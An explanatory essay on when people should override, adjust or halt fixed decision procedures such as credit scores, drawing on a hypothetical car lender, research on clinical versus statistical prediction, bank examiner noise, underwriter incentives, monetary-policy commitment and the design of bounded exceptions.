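# When human judgment should override a fixed decision procedure

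## What a fixed procedure, an override and a halt are

A fixed decision procedure is a rule, checklist, statistical model or algorithm that people agree on before a case arises to determine what to do given stated inputs. Lenders use such procedures to grant loans, courts to advise judges on bail, hospitals to sort patients, trading firms to place orders, and companies that run AI agents to settle which actions an agent may take without asking. These organisations usually also give some people discretion, the authority to depart from the procedure and decide a case by their own judgment. When they should use it depends on what they know that the procedure leaves out and on how many cases the departure covers.

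A hypothetical car lender receives 10,000 applications a month and scores each from 0 to 1,000, based on the applicant's payment history, income and debts and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the car. The lender's software approves applications that score 700 or above, refuses those below 600, and refers the rest to an underwriter, an employee who judges credit risk. In a typical month, it approves 6,000 applications, refuses 2,500 and refers 1,500. An underwriter can also open any of the 8,500 files the software decided and change the result before it takes effect.

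Real car lenders work in much this way. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes US lenders whose systems approve each application, reject it or refer it to an analyst. The systems refer an application if its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if its data are incomplete or contradictory, as when a Social Security number does not match an address. The analyst judges the application afresh, but cannot see everything that drove the system's recommendation.

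At the invented lender, the fixed procedure is the score together with the two cut-offs, because the score alone doesn't determine the decision. "Fixed procedure" is a broader term than "model" in banking regulation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This definition excludes plain if-then rules, and the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are too new. Models, if-then rules, and generative and agentic AI can all be fixed procedures.

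The underwriter is a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can change, the procedure's output before it takes effect. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), staff at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, decided every loan from 2016 to 2020, an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided with the model's recommendation in front of them. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that errors are caught, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

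The usual argument for keeping the underwriter is that the underwriter has private information, meaning relevant information that the person knows and the procedure does not use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, uses X for the characteristics that both the algorithm and the judge have, and V for those that only the judge has. Private information need not be confidential, so bank statements in the lender's own files count if the score ignores them. Khoei gives examples from car lending. An underwriter may see that an old bankruptcy is still lowering the score of someone whose finances are now strong (bankruptcies stay on US credit reports for seven to ten years), or that a stated income is implausibly high for the applicant's occupation.

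Some of this information is hard, which means it is recorded and verifiable, like a credit score. Some is soft, which means a person learns it by contact and inquiry. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, contrast a borrower's record of paying bills on time, which anyone can check, with the borrower's honesty, which a loan officer can only judge. An officer could rate honesty from one to five, but the rating would be hard information only if every other officer meant the same thing by a three. Liberti and Petersen treat the distinction as a continuum and point out that a bank's private information can be hard or soft.

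If the underwriter keeps correcting the score with hard information, such as bank statements, the lender can add that information to the score and stop relying on the underwriter to notice it. Soft information is harder to add to a score, so it gives a more lasting reason for discretion. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in loan-level data from a lender to small businesses. Loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they used more soft information. They added less when they had agency problems, meaning that their interests conflicted with the lender's.

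### Overrides, overlays and halts

In an override, a person replaces the procedure's output in a single case. Suppose an applicant scores 720, enough for automatic approval, but the underwriter refuses the loan after learning that the applicant's employer will close its plant in March. Lenders call an override high-side if, like this one, it treats the applicant less favourably than the algorithm did, and low-side if it treats the applicant more favourably (Asurity, *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, 2023).

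An override needs a fact about one applicant that is true, bears on repayment and is not already counted in the score. A recent missed payment may be alarming, but the score includes it, so an underwriter who marks the applicant down for it counts it twice. When the fact is rare and decisive enough to make the prediction plainly wrong, the applicant is what the psychologist Paul Meehl called a broken-leg case.

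Suppose that the plant employs a third of its town, and that 400 of the lender's borrowers live there. Overriding them one by one would be slow and uneven. The lender can instead take 40 points off the score of every applicant from the town. This is an overlay, a judgment-based adjustment to a whole class of a model's outputs while the model stays in use. An overlay should be based on evidence of bias in a segment, which single cases cannot supply. If the score implies that 2% of those 400 borrowers will default (stop repaying), the lender should expect 8 defaults, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 14. Twenty defaults would be good evidence of bias, but any one of them alone would not be evidence, because one borrower in fifty with that score defaults anyway.

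Often the lender cannot wait for the twenty. The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviews how 51 banks set money aside for expected loan losses from risks such as energy supply and geopolitics, for which past data are too thin to fit a model. Overlays, which apply judgment to a whole class of loans, account for roughly a quarter of the loss coverage on performing loans (those still being repaid). The ECB prefers an overlay with a sound method behind it to a model fitted to too little data. It wants the adjustment aimed at the right segment, because a trade war may bankrupt exporters without reducing national output. The review also found that the provisions banks made through overlays were correlated with their profits before provisioning, while the provisions from their models were not. The ECB takes this as a sign that banks had used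 overlays to manage their reported earnings.

A halt suspends the procedure for all cases until someone decides to restart it. The lender might consider one if it had reason to doubt the whole model, for example because defaults were rising in every town and at every score, or because a credit bureau had been sending it corrupted data for a week. To override, the underwriter needs a better answer for the case in hand, and to apply an overlay the lender needs some idea of the size and direction of the error. A halt needs only good reason to think that the outputs are untrustworthy, even if nobody yet knows what the right ones would be. But it is much more disruptive, because the lender loses all the decisions the procedure would have got right, and 8,500 applications a month that used to be decided automatically now wait for underwriters whose normal load is 1,500. Some organisations therefore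 set a tripwire, a threshold chosen in advance that triggers a review or a halt when it is crossed. The lender could set one for the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment.

Regulators define these terms differently. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) groups overlays and overrides together as "post-model adjustments". Its closest equivalent to a halt is a provision that firms should consider limiting a model's use, or prohibiting it for specific purposes, when validation finds significant deficiencies or tests show a significant breach of performance standards.

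Treating overrides and overlays as the same thing hides the difference in the evidence each requires. But sixty overrides in a month that all give "plant closure" as the reason amount to an overlay that nobody approved. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms to consider whether recurring adjustments for the same limitation point to a flaw in the model's design. US examiners had a similar concern decades earlier. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the OCC, which regulates national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring that examiners had found. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) records that the agencies withdrew this guidance in April 2026.

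### Regimes and regime shocks

The lender fitted its score to past loans, so the score's accuracy on new loans depends on how closely they resemble the past ones. A regime is a period in which the relation between the procedure's inputs and the outcomes stays roughly stable. A regime shock is an abrupt change in that relation that makes past data misleading about new cases. In the table, the lender earns $500 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $12,000 when a borrower defaults.

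| Applicants scoring 700–749 | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 20 | 60 |
| Default rate | 2% | 6% |
| Average result per loan | $250 gain | $250 loss |

The applicants have the same scores in both columns, and the software treats them identically, but a score of 720 now implies a higher risk of default. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 4%, so it now loses money on a score band that used to be profitable. An underwriter reading files one at a time would notice little, because 94 of every 100 borrowers still repay and each application looks like the ones that did well last year.

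How much of the procedure remains usable depends on the shock. If default rates triple at every score, the score still ranks applicants correctly, and raising the cut-off may be enough to fix the procedure. If the shock hits only some occupations, a restaurant manager with a score of 760 may now be a worse risk than a nurse with a score of 690, and changing the cut-off can't correct that ranking.

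The COVID-19 pandemic was a regime shock for US car lenders, though a far smaller one than the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Khoei studied loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, which became much more likely to let software decide at certain credit-score thresholds. Borrowers just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so a difference in their default rates can reasonably be attributed to whether software or a person decided. Khoei found no significant difference before the pandemic, but after it began, the automated loans defaulted more often than those people had approved. Khoei attributes this partly to forbearance: lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments, which inflated credit scores, and human underwriters could discount the inflated scores. The comparison covers only borrowers near the thresholds, who had fairly good credit, but Khoei found a similar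 deterioration when comparing fully automated lenders with lenders that used both software and people.

One warning sign is a model working outside the range of the data its builders used. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls that range the model's operating boundaries and tells firms to assume the risk is higher beyond them, for instance when economic indices reach levels the sample never contained. The check has to cover economic conditions as well as applicants, because a score of 720 is well inside the lender's old data both before and after the shock.

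### Better on average, or better in the disagreements

Whether a person should override a procedure depends on who decides better in the cases where the two disagree and the person, having seen the procedure's output, still wants to change it. Those are the only cases an override affects. People arguing about discretion tend to confuse this question with that of who decides better on average when the person and the procedure each decide every case. The procedure often does better on average, as it did in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2024), a randomised experiment in car lending.

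An underwriter who is less accurate than a procedure overall can still improve on it by overriding selected cases. Suppose that, of 1,000 applications, the procedure decides 900 correctly and the underwriter working alone decides 850 correctly. They disagree on 150, of which the underwriter gets 50 right and the procedure 100. If the underwriter overrode all 150, the lender would have 850 correct decisions, fewer than if it had forbidden overrides. If the underwriter instead overrides only the 40 where they have information that the procedure lacks, and is right in 30 of them, the lender has 900 + 30 − 10 = 920 correct decisions, more than either achieves alone. In general, if the person overrides a share *d* of all cases and is right in a share *q* of those, accuracy changes by *d*(2*q* − 1), which is positive whenever *q* exceeds one half.

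That threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but a default costs the lender more than refusing an applicant who would have repaid. If the underwriter refuses 100 applicants whom the procedure would have approved, and only 5 of them would have defaulted, the underwriter is wrong 95 times, yet the lender avoids $60,000 in losses and forgoes $47,500 in earnings. If the underwriter instead approves 100 applicants whom the procedure would have refused, and 95 of them repay, the lender is $12,500 worse off even though the underwriter was right 95 times.

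Field evidence on the second question is mixed. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and found results consistent with discretion helping. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), a researcher on a loan experiment reports that evaluators improved decisions when they overrode the model mainly where its signals looked inconsistent, and made them worse when they disagreed with it too much. People can also err by keeping their own answer. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. In 21% of all cases, they disagreed and the AI was right, but people took its answer in only 34% of those.

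The bail study by Angelova and colleagues measures overrides most directly. Misconduct before trial, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, depends partly on how many defendants a judge releases, so the study compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about the same years of experience as the others and overrode it at similar rates, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

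## Choosing which decisions to fix in advance

The bail judges were departing from an algorithm already in use. An organisation must first choose which decisions to put into a procedure. Besides ordinary car loans, the invented lender decides whether a borrower who has fallen behind may skip some payments, whether to lend on converted vans, of which it sees about 30 a year, and whether to lend a taxi company $2 million for a new fleet. It could write a rule for each decision or leave it to an underwriter.

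There are four main arguments for a rule. A formula may predict better than people do, it gives the same answer for the same file, and commission doesn't influence its answer. The fourth argument is that if the organisation can't easily abandon the rule, outsiders will expect the organisation to follow it and will act accordingly. This argument would hold even if the underwriters predicted perfectly.

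### Accuracy

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of people with formulas back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

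By 1954, when Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared clinical with statistical prediction. In clinical prediction a person weighs the evidence in their head, and in statistical prediction a formula or table combines it. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but after a later critic corrected that result, the formula had done at least as well in every study. In several, the clinicians also had more information. College counsellors predicting first-year grades had interviewed each student and read an eight-page personal record, while the formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors matched the formula for women and did worse for men.

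*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest count, found formulas about 10% more accurate than people on average. Grove and Meehl report that in the same 136 studies, the formula won 64, people won 8, and 64 were ties. A win required a margin roughly equivalent to being right 60% of the time rather than 50%. Under other analyses, the formula's share of wins falls as low as 33% and people's rises as high as 16%. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and the eight studies they won had no obvious feature in common.

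People did as well as the formula in nearly half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a reason to use the formula, because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply an equation. The tally also leaves out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. Excluding these comparisons was necessary for a fair contest, but it makes the tally of little use for deciding how to divide cases between people and a formula, as a lender does when its software refers some applications to an underwriter.

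The winning formulas were often crude. In the 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes an attempt to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. The predictors were an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38, and one that gave all three predictors equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is shaky because it covers only 23 of the students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Leaving out the applicants it thought worst of probably lowers the correlation.

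Equal weights can predict new cases better than weights fitted to a small sample, because fitting reproduces the sample's chance patterns. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 past cases per predictor before they do better.

Dawes explains the general result by arguing that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

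Even a formula that imitates an expert tends to beat the expert, because it applies the expert's usual weights without the lapses. In a study of psychiatric diagnosis, such formulas beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they imitated. The one published exception Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right and the formulas that imitated them got 72%. When a second researcher rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and repeated the comparison, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated.

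This suggests dividing each of the lender's decisions between the underwriters and the formula. Underwriters choose what goes on the form and score the items that need judgment, such as how stable an applicant's job looks, and the formula combines the scores.

### Consistency

A formula that is no more accurate than the average underwriter still has the advantage of giving two identical files the same answer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call "disagreement among professionals considering the same information" noise. Their example is two felons who both deserve five years in prison but get three and seven, so both sentences are wrong even though their average is correct.

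The same thing happens with loans. The lender breaks even at a default risk of 4%. One underwriter refuses everyone above 3%, and another accepts everyone up to 5%. Their limits average the correct 4%, but the losses from their errors add up. The strict underwriter turns away applicants with a 3.5% risk, each worth an average of $62.50 to the lender, and the lenient one accepts applicants with a 4.5% risk, each of whom costs the lender an average of $62.50.

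Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, measured noise among US bank examiners, who visit banks and rate their soundness from 1 (best) to 5. A rating of 3 or worse counts as unsatisfactory and brings much stricter supervision. Regulators rotate examiners among the banks in a region, so over time each examiner should see a similar mix of banks, and consistently harsher ratings can be attributed to the examiner rather than the banks. The data cover 13,020 examinations between 1998 and early 2020.

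Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, at each examination, a bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1 because of who the examiner is. When a harsh examiner worsened a bank's rating by one point, the bank held about 24% more capital a year later, relative to the median bank, and its lending grew much more slowly. In states where ratings were hard to predict, banks held more capital and lent less even before an examiner had marked them down.

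Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined their findings. They rate six components separately, including capital, earnings and the quality of management, and then choose an overall rating. Examiners gave about half of the weight to management, the component most open to opinion, and differed in how they weighted the rest.

However, the examiners' judgment was also useful. The part of a rating that a bank's accounts could not explain predicted whether the bank's existing loans would go bad in the next quarter. The ratings also predicted trouble better than a simple algorithm did. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against the strong form of Meehl's conclusion, but their algorithm was a weak comparison. They built it by fitting the examiners' past ratings to figures from the banks' accounts, so it imitated the examiners with less information than they had. A formula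 fitted to what later happened to the banks would have been harder to beat.

The best arrangement in the study may be to have examiners rate each component, then combine their ratings using fixed weights. Examiners who departed furthest from the algorithm predicted no better than those who stayed close to it. When Agarwal and colleagues applied fixed weights to the examiners' component ratings, with 29% on management, the result predicted changes in loan performance slightly better than the examiners' own overall ratings. The examiners' overall ratings better predicted the next year's rating, but the next examiner may simply have started from the previous rating.

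Fixed weights would have got at least one important case wrong. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners rated it 3 for management and 2 for everything else, and gave it an overall 3. If management had carried a fixed weight of 29%, the same ratings would have averaged 2.29, which rounds to a satisfactory 2.

### Incentives

An underwriter may know the right answer but have a reason to give a different one. The best evidence on this is the experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, which compared people with an automated system at a US lender that buys subprime car loans from dealers.

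*Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), a preliminary draft of the same study, describes the set-up. A dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders at once. Each lender's underwriter decides whether to bid for the loan and at what price, usually against three to ten competitors, and the dealer picks the best bid. Underwriters at the lender studied earned a monthly commission, so they had a reason to bid low and win. From the end of 2012, the lender randomly assigned each application either to an underwriter or to a system that did the whole job alone. This produced about 140,000 loans, roughly half from each.

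In the published results, the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. In the draft, the underwriters' loans returned a profit of about 26% of the money invested, and the machine's returned about 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate was 23.5% for the underwriters' loans and about 1.6 points lower for the machine's. The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest.

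On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the machine performed about equally. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. In the draft, the profit gap reached 20.8% for borrowers who had a below-average credit score, above-average debts for their income and a past bankruptcy. People usually say that human judgment matters most for borrowers like these.

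The gap was even wider at one of the lender's limits. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky deal could bid generously at 125% and still comply, and the underwriters' loans clustered there. At that limit, the machine's profit advantage was 24.7%, and the underwriters' loans were 40.2% more likely to default within three years. This fixed rule limited only the size of the loan and let underwriters on commission choose the borrower and the price.

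Jansen and colleagues attribute the machine's advantage partly to these conflicts of interest and partly to the difficulty of weighing dozens of variables at once. Random assignment shows that the machine did better, but not how much each cause contributed. The clustering at 125% is hard to explain by complexity alone. If commission is the main problem, the lender could have changed how it paid its underwriters, but nobody tested how salaried underwriters would have done.

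Two features of the data affect the estimated size of the effect. About half of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining profits. Among loans whose full term had passed, the gap was 9.5%. The data also included only loans the lender made, not applications it refused or lost to competitors.

The underwriters did have some information of their own, since dealers sometimes told them things that helped a borrower get credit. But a dealer profits when the loan goes through, so this soft information needs discounting, and an underwriter who wants to win the deal has little reason to discount it.

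### Commitment

Some decisions go wrong even when the person making them is accurate, consistent and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but the government would have done better with a law against building there or a credible refusal to build dams.

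The economists worked out the argument most fully for inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write the loss that a policymaker wants to keep low as

loss = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The first term is the harm inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprising people. Surprise inflation can raise employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to it.

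If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the loss is π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ). People form their expectation, πᵉ, before the policymaker chooses π. With πᵉ fixed, raising inflation adds harm at a rate of π and benefit at a rate of 2, so the policymaker's best choice is π = 2, whatever people expected. People can work this out, so they expect 2. The surprise is then zero, and the loss is 2²/2 = 2.

If a law binds the policymaker to zero inflation, people expect zero, they get zero, and the loss is 0. Inflation surprises no one in either case, so the policymaker who was free to choose got inflation without any benefit. The table gives the loss for each combination.

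| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker chooses 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Policymaker chooses 2 | −2 | 2 |

In both columns, the policymaker does better by 2 by choosing inflation of 2. Barro and Gordon call this gain in the left-hand column the temptation to renege, because once people believe a promise of zero inflation, breaking it turns a loss of 0 into a gain of 2. Good intentions are not enough, since in the right-hand column a policymaker who delivers zero inflation to a public that expects 2 suffers a loss of 4, the worst result in the table.

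A policymaker's reputation can partly replace a binding law. Barro and Gordon suppose that, after a broken promise, people expect the high rate for one period before they trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation then gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. Because people value the future less than the present, the loss is slightly too small to deter cheating, and the promise is not credible. A promise of slightly higher inflation is credible because it leaves less to gain by cheating. If the policymaker counts next period's losses at 90% of today's, the lowest rate that reputation alone can support is about 0.11. This rate rises toward 2 as the policymaker cares less about the future.

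The argument applies only when people act on what they expect the decision to be. A hospital's willingness to relax its treatment rules for very sick patients doesn't make anyone sicker. But borrowers do respond to what they expect a lender to do. Suppose that each month 100 of a lender's borrowers lose their jobs and fall behind, and that letting one of them skip three payments costs the lender $1,000 less than repossessing the car. Granting all 100 requests saves $100,000. Then word gets around that anyone who calls can skip payments, so 300 borrowers who could have paid also call, and granting their requests costs the lender $400 each. The lender is now $20,000 a month worse off than if it had granted no requests, even though an underwriter looking at any one jobless borrower would have been right to say yes.

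A flat refusal is a harsh way to solve this. The lender would do better to write an exception into the rule, promising in advance to give the three months to anyone who can document a job loss.

### Reasons to leave a decision open

The best-known reason to allow discretion is private information, but the evidence on it conflicts. The bank examiners knew things that were not in the accounts, and this helped them. Most of the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's tally had more information than the formula but did not outperform it. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. So meeting the applicant does not by itself justify giving an underwriter discretion. The case for discretion is strongest when the relevant facts are too rare or too varied for the lender to add to the form.

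Rare types of case raise a different problem because there may be no formula for them. With 30 converted vans a year and five predictors, Dawes's minimum of 15 to 20 cases per predictor means waiting about three years. Even that is too short for loans, because at a default rate of 2% the lender would have seen only about two defaults by then. Dawes would still not rely on intuition. He would use an equally weighted sum of the factors underwriters think important, which requires no past outcomes, only confidence about whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

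High stakes justify spending more time on a case. If an underwriter's review costs $50, it pays for itself on car loans when it prevents one $12,000 default in every 240 files, assuming it turns away no good borrowers. On the taxi fleet, where a default might cost $800,000, one in 16,000 would be enough. The underwriter can spend the extra time checking that the company's accounts are genuine instead of second-guessing the formula. The car-lending experiment gives no reason to think that people are better at the difficult cases.

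Grove and Meehl argue that odds apply even to a single momentous decision, which people sometimes deny. They imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with one. The prisoner would care a great deal which revolver to pick up.

Slow feedback is a better reason for caution than it first appears. In the draft of the car-lending study, the default rates of the machine's loans and the underwriters' loans did not differ after 12 or 18 months. A gap appeared at 24 months and widened to 8.3% at 36. A lender that checked at 18 months would have concluded that choosing between the machine and the underwriters made no difference to defaults. If the machine had been worse, the delay would have been expensive. The invented lender approves 6,000 loans a month automatically, so a flaw that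 takes two years to show up would affect 144,000 loans. A dozen underwriters who disagree with each other waste money every month, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistake for two years.

Slow feedback is a reason to have underwriters decide a random share of the files for a few years, as the lender in the experiment did, so that their results can be compared with the machine's. It doesn't improve the underwriters' judgment, because they wait just as long to learn about their own mistakes.

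### A test for each type of decision

The lender can start with its closed files. For each type of decision with enough of them, it takes 100 loans that defaulted and 100 that were repaid, hides the outcomes and asks two underwriters to separately identify the loans that defaulted. It then scores the same files with a formula fitted to other loans, or with an equally weighted sum if there are too few loans to fit one. This shows whether the underwriters beat the formula and how often they disagree with each other. It can't show whether they would have found good borrowers among the applicants the lender refused, because those applicants have no loan outcomes.

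The lender also has to look beyond the files to find out whether the person deciding gains from a particular answer, through commission or otherwise, and whether anyone outside would behave differently if they knew how the lender was going to decide.

The hypothetical lender should fix the decision in advance if the formula does at least as well as the underwriters. If the underwriters do better, the lender should ask them which facts made the difference, add any recurring ones to the form, and run the comparison again. If the underwriters still do better, they should keep making the decision, unless the harm from their incentives or from outsiders' reactions is likely to outweigh the benefit of their judgment.

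| Decision | What the lender finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car loans | Plenty of outcomes; formula ahead; dealers press underwriters for approvals | Fixes the decision |
| Skipped payments | Underwriters judge single cases well; borrowers learn what to ask for | Fixes the decision, with stated exceptions |
| Converted vans | Too few outcomes to fit a formula; underwriters often disagree | Underwriters score each item; equal weights combine the scores |
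| $2 million fleet loan | Almost no past cases; every company is different | Leaves the decision to people, who first see a simple score |

The evidence for fixing decisions on ordinary car loans in advance is strong, but it comes from a long American expansion. The loans in the experiment date from 2013 onwards and the data stop in July 2019, so the experiment can't show how either the machine or the underwriters would have done in a recession. The bank examiners' data include the 2008 crisis, but Agarwal and colleagues compare examiners working in the same state in the same quarter. Their comparison shows which examiners were harsher than others, but not whether all of them were too lenient in 2006.

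Grove and Meehl considered whether a formula would still work on a new group of people. They argue that a formula that beats clinicians by 20% where researchers tested it could lose 10% on the new group and still be ahead, and that the clinicians' own judgment might also be less accurate there. They make this argument for cases where nobody has a positive reason to think the new group is very different, and a regime shock is such a reason.

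Simple formulas can keep working after some shocks. Dawes's equal weights work well even when the importance of each predictor changes, as long as each is still related to the outcome in the same direction. They fail when that direction reverses for a predictor. If house prices are rising, a borrower with a large mortgage may be a good risk, because they can sell at a profit when money runs short. If prices fall, the same mortgage makes them a bad risk. A lender could not learn this from past loans made while prices were rising, however many there were.

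The lender can also cause a change by fixing the rule. Kydland and Prescott, following the economist Robert Lucas, point out that people adjust their behaviour to a new policy, so relations that held under the old policy may no longer hold. In the car-lending experiment, neither the dealers nor the borrowers knew that a machine was deciding half of the applications. The experiment's results therefore come from before any dealer had tried to learn what the machine would accept.

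## Writing the exceptions into the procedure

The lender's fixed rule for ordinary car loans will sometimes give an answer that nobody at the lender would defend. Suppose the software refuses everyone who scores below 600, and an applicant scores 590 because the credit bureau has mixed up her record with that of someone with the same name who went bankrupt. The lender has to decide in advance whether an underwriter may approve such an applicant, and how to word that permission so that underwriters can't use it to approve anyone they feel sorry for.

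In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that general laws meet cases they don't fit because lawmakers write in general terms and cannot foresee everything. He called the remedy equity, "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality" (translation from the online library IntraText). The person deciding asks what the lawmaker would have put into the law had they known of the case. Aristotle compared the result to a builder's ruler made of lead, which bends to fit the stone.

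This test allows only the exceptions the lender would have written, whatever the underwriter thinks best. The lender would have made an exception for the mixed-up record if it had thought of it. But it chose how much missed payments should count when it built the score. If an applicant scores 590 because of two missed payments last year, an underwriter who excuses them and approves the loan is changing the lender's rule. The test's weakness is that the underwriter applies it, and an underwriter on commission will easily believe that the lender would have agreed.

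Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, objects to open-ended equity because a rule that yields whenever it gives the wrong answer no longer works as a rule. To find out whether the cut-off is wrong for an applicant, the underwriter has to judge the whole file, which makes the cut-off redundant. If a review costs $50, judging all 8,500 files that the software decides each month would cost $425,000. The lender would also lose the consistency it wanted and the protection against commission.

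A useful rule has to give some wrong answers, though Schauer accepts that a rule can yield when the reasons against it are especially strong. Critics object that nobody can tell whether the reasons are strong enough without weighing all of them, which means judging whole files again.

A limited exception avoids this problem. The underwriter can check for a mixed-up record by comparing dates of birth and calling the bureau, without judging whether the applicant deserves a loan. If the record is the applicant's, the cut-off still applies, even if the underwriter thinks it's wrong. Aristotle is right that the lender will need exceptions, and Schauer is right that "the rule gave the wrong answer" can't be the ground for one. The lender can limit an exception by its grounds, how far it goes, what the person who uses it must give up, or how often people can use it.

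### Listed grounds

Listing an exception also strengthens the rule in every other case. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal maxim that an exception is evidence of a rule. For example, a sign offering free parking on Sundays implies that drivers pay on other days. By listing mixed-up records as a ground for an exception, the lender tells underwriters that two missed payments are not a ground, even if they are excusable.

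Holton also discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule. A list therefore needs a catch-all, which is vague. For example, the UK Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, point out that people are unlikely to agree on which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government could use the power in milder ones.

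US aviation law gives pilots an exception in similarly broad words. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), allows a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action to deviate from any of the flight rules in part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. Air traffic controllers usually hear sooner, because under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), pilots who depart from a clearance are told to notify them as soon as possible and get an amended one.

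The lack of time to ask anyone explains this trust better than the fact that the pilot is aboard and will share the consequences. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots, who are on the ground, the same permission in nearly the same words. An underwriter can almost always wait an hour for a colleague's approval, so the lender has little reason to copy the pilot's rule.

### A bounded range

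The economist Bengt Holmström studied a general form of the lender's problem, in which you have to choose which decisions to leave to someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Often the best answer is to set a range and let them choose freely within it.

Suppose the lender lets underwriters adjust a score for facts the score leaves out. The right adjustment is equally likely to be anything from −60 to +60 points, and only the underwriter knows it. Because of commission, the underwriter always wants an adjustment 20 points too high. The lender measures harm by the square of the error, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. The table gives the average harm for this underwriter and for one who wants an adjustment 60 points too high.

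| What the lender allows | Underwriter adds 20 too many | Underwriter adds 60 too many |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Any adjustment | 400 | 3,600 |
| Any adjustment up to the best cap | 311 (cap of +40) | 1,200 (cap of 0) |

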